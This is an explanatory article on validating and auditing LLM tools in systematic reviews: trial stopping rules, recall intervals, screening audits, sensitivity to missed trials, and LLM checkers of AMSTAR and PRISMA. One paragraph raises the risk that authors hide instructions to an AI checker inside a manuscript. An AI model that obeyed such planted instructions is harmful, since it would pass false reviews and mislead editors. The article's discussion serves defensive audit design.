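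The second limit for major errors also looks wrong in both tables. Flemyng explains that a review should stop using a tool if even the most optimistic estimate of its performance falls short. The optimistic end of the interval is the upper one for recall but the lower one for errors. Suppose a tool makes 12 major errors in 1,000 data items, a rate of 1.2% with an interval of about 0.7% to 2.1%. Under the June table, the review would have to drop it, although its error rate is less than half the human-only team's 2.7% in the earlier study. This is probably a slip in the column heading, but it would matter a great deal if anyone applied it literally.

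### What does it mean if a tool stays in?

Suppose a tool finds 56 of the 60 eligible studies in the updates it screens. Its recall is 93.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 97% (Wilson method). The tool stays in the study because its recall is above 80% and the upper limit of the interval is above 95%.

That shows only that the researchers have not ruled the tool out. Its true recall could be 96%, but it could also be 85%, in which case it would miss 15 of every 100 eligible studies. The rule is lenient because it keeps a tool when the result is uncertain. With 60 eligible studies, a tool stays in if it finds 54 of them. A tool with a true recall of 85% has about an 18% chance of doing that, and one with 90% has about a 61% chance.

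A usual non-inferiority test uses the lower end of the interval instead, and requires evidence that the tool performs acceptably. If the lowest acceptable recall were 90%, the lower confidence limit would have to be above 90%. The tool in the example fails because its lower limit is 84%. To pass, it would have had to find at least 59 of the 60 studies. In a trial with a human control group, the worst plausible difference between the tool and the people must be smaller than the margin.

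| Studies found | Recall | 95% interval | CESAR's rule | Is recall shown to be above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 of 60 | 88.3% | 78% to 94% | Out | No |
| 56 of 60 | 93.3% | 84% to 97% | Stays in | No |
| 59 of 60 | 98.3% | 91% to 99.7% | Stays in | Yes |
| 840 of 900 | 93.3% | 92% to 95% | Out | Yes |

The tool in the last row has the same recall as the 56-of-60 tool, but its larger sample narrows the interval enough to put the upper end, 94.8%, just below the limit. It therefore has to be withdrawn, while the 56-of-60 tool stays in use despite having much less evidence in its favour.

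The numbers in CESAR are more likely to resemble the first three rows. The 23 Cochrane reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used had about 12 eligible studies each, so seven reviews of that size would give a tool about 84 eligible studies. An update may add only a few new studies to a review.

A lenient rule makes sense for an interim analysis, which is meant to keep author teams from wasting months on a hopeless tool. But Flemyng and Gartlehner both call the second limit a "non-inferiority margin", so a vendor whose tool passes could truthfully report that it "met Cochrane's non-inferiority margin". A guideline panel could easily read this as proof that the tool is about as good as two people. Gartlehner describes the planned analysis as exploratory and descriptive, which fairly reflects what so few reviews can support.

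### An audit that one review team could run

A single team can use the same approach without running a platform trial. Flemyng says a team using any LLM-based tool should either have people verify the output or validate the tool inside the review, because nobody fully understands how LLMs reach their answers. For screening, validation is the realistic choice. The suggested procedure below builds on that advice and uses the zinc review as an example.

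#### Before screening starts

The team writes its thresholds into the protocol, along with the tool's role, the size of the pilot and what happens if the tool fails. The wording should be specific enough for anyone to check, such as "The tool will exclude records only if it finds at least 59 of 60 known eligible trials; otherwise two people will screen everything." A statement like "We will assess the tool's performance" doesn't commit the team to any threshold or action. The team should also state whether the threshold applies to the measured result or to the lower confidence limit, since a tool that finds 56 of 60 trials would meet a 90% minimum on the measured result but not on the lower limit.

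The next step is to pilot the tool on records that people have already labelled. A team updating an old review can use the records from the previous version, and a team starting afresh can borrow labelled records from reviews of similar treatments. The model may have seen those published reviews in training, so a good score is less convincing than a bad one. A small random sample of the new search is also worth labelling, because it will show whether the tool handles missing abstracts or unusual record formats. It would be a poor main source, though, because 500 of the 5,000 zinc records would contain only about two of the 20 eligible trials. The final test should use only labelled records that the team did not use to refine the prompt.

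After the pilot, the team freezes the dated model version, the prompt, the settings and the inclusion threshold. On a commercial platform, it may have to ask the vendor to promise in writing not to change the model during the review, or at least to give notice of any change. Each day it uses the tool, the team could also run the same 50 labelled records through it, including some borderline ones. If several decisions suddenly changed, that would suggest that the model or its set-up had changed. If the model has to change, the team should repeat the pilot and screen all the records again, so that the same model screens every zinc trial.

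#### While the tool is working

For every record, the software should log the model's decision and reason, any human decision, the time of each, and whether the person had already seen the model's answer. The times show how people worked. If someone approved 400 exclusions in ten minutes, or 1.5 seconds each, the team cannot honestly call that human review. The log also shows how often people overruled the model to include a record, and how often to exclude one.

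Someone who did not choose the tool then draws a random sample of the excluded records and reads them. A small review would need to sample most of the excluded records to guarantee 95% recall, so many teams will have to accept a weaker guarantee. That is acceptable if they report how many missed studies the sample could not rule out, and not just that they "found no errors".

When the tool misses a trial, the team should correct the error and look for similar ones. If the tool rejected the trial because the abstract mentioned only "early treatment", the team can search the excluded records for similar wording and have a person read every match. The team should then draw a new random sample from the remaining excluded records. It cannot use the original sample to test the fix, because it has already used that sample to find the problem.

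#### After the results are in

The last step is to work out whether the remaining errors could change the conclusion. For data extraction, the team corrects each error it finds and recalculates the pooled result. It should start with the trials that carry the most weight. In the zinc example, one of the two trials carries four-fifths of the weight and accounts for all of the benefit, so an hour spent checking it is more useful than an hour spread over several small trials.

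For missed studies, the team can ask how much missing evidence it would take to overturn the result. The two zinc trials have a total weight of 5 and a pooled benefit of 1.6 days. If the tool missed trials that found no effect, with a combined weight of W, the corrected benefit would be:

(5 × 1.6) ÷ (5 + W) = 8 ÷ (5 + W)

If half a day is the smallest benefit patients would care about, W would have to reach 11 to bring the estimate down to that threshold, which would take 11 missed trials the size of the smaller one. If the sample of exclusions limits the number of missed trials to five, and each has a weight of 1, the estimate is still 0.8 days.

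However, the confidence interval would change from 0.7 to 2.5 days to about 0.2 to 1.4 days. Because it would then extend below half a day, the team would have reason to lower its certainty in the finding. The calculation assumes that the missed trials are small and found no effect. One large missed trial, or a few that found harm, could weaken the finding more, so the team should also try less favourable assumptions.

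A team that completes this audit would have a much stronger claim to human oversight than one that only chose its tool carefully, because someone would have read a sample of what the tool discarded and traced the consequences of discarding it.

### Can AI do the checking?

Much of this work is tedious, so auditors may want to hand it to another model. They may also want to use an LLM to appraise finished reviews, since a person needs about an hour to apply AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS and an LLM could do it in about a minute. By 2024, researchers were comparing LLMs with human raters on PRISMA and the original 11-item AMSTAR, but the models they tested are now obsolete. *Evaluation of automated assessments of systematic review adherence* is a protocol for a planned study and does not yet report results.

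Future results will need careful reading, because an LLM can score well on individual items and still often get the overall rating wrong. If an LLM answers each of the seven critical items in AMSTAR 2 correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated, it will get all seven right in only 48% of reviews. Among reviews with no flaws, it would rate 37% low because it wrongly found one critical flaw, and another 15% critically low because it wrongly found two or more. Human appraisers have the same problem, since two of them often disagree on an item, but they can discuss any item that would decide the rating. Similarly, a person could recheck every critical item the model marks as failed, though this would not catch flaws the model overlooked.

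As with screening, accuracy can be misleading. If the reviews in a test satisfy 85% of PRISMA items, a checker that marks every item as met is 85% accurate. An editor needs to know what share of the unmet items the checker catches.

PRISMA should be the easiest of the three for an LLM, because it covers only reporting. ROBIS should be the hardest, since LLMs have done poorly when judging bias in individual trials. One of the Cochrane methods groups is co-leading a partial update of PRISMA 2020 to cover AI tools, so users would have to test even an automated checker with a perfect PRISMA score again on the new items.

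An LLM that reads only the manuscript cannot check whether the description is true, and neither can a human appraiser. It would accept a claim of independent screening even if one of the two people had approved the model's exclusions after 1.5 seconds each. Even honest authors could make this worse by running the same checker on their draft and revising it until every item passed. Dishonest authors could hide an instruction to the checker in the manuscript, a risk that NICE has raised about included papers. Giving the checker the logs as well as the text would help it detect false descriptions, but would not help against hidden instructions.

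#### Errors that the checker shares

The more serious risk is that the checking model makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 numbers and gets 40 wrong. Sixteen are random slips, such as swapped digits, and 24 come from misreading tables in which a footnote changes the meaning of a column. If the checking model catches 80% of the slips but misreads the same footnotes, it will catch about 13 of the 40 errors, or roughly a third.

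The team might not discover this by planting errors, the test suggested earlier for human checkers. If the team plants 20 swapped digits, the checker will find about 16 and seem 80% effective. Planted errors therefore need to resemble the tool's real ones. The best source of examples is the pilot, where people have already identified the tool's mistakes.

As with a second screener, a checking model from a different company may share fewer of the first model's mistakes. It should extract the numbers again from the original PDF without seeing the earlier answers. Where a rule is enough, ordinary code is safer than a second model. Code can check quotations and standard deviations, and confirm that the counts in the flow diagram add up.

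An AI checker can therefore add to an audit even if it misses many errors, provided that people check what it flags and treat a lack of flags as only weak evidence that there are no errors. If a checker flags 30 excluded zinc records and two turn out to be eligible, the team has recovered two trials with 15 minutes of reading. If it flags none, a person still needs to read the random sample.
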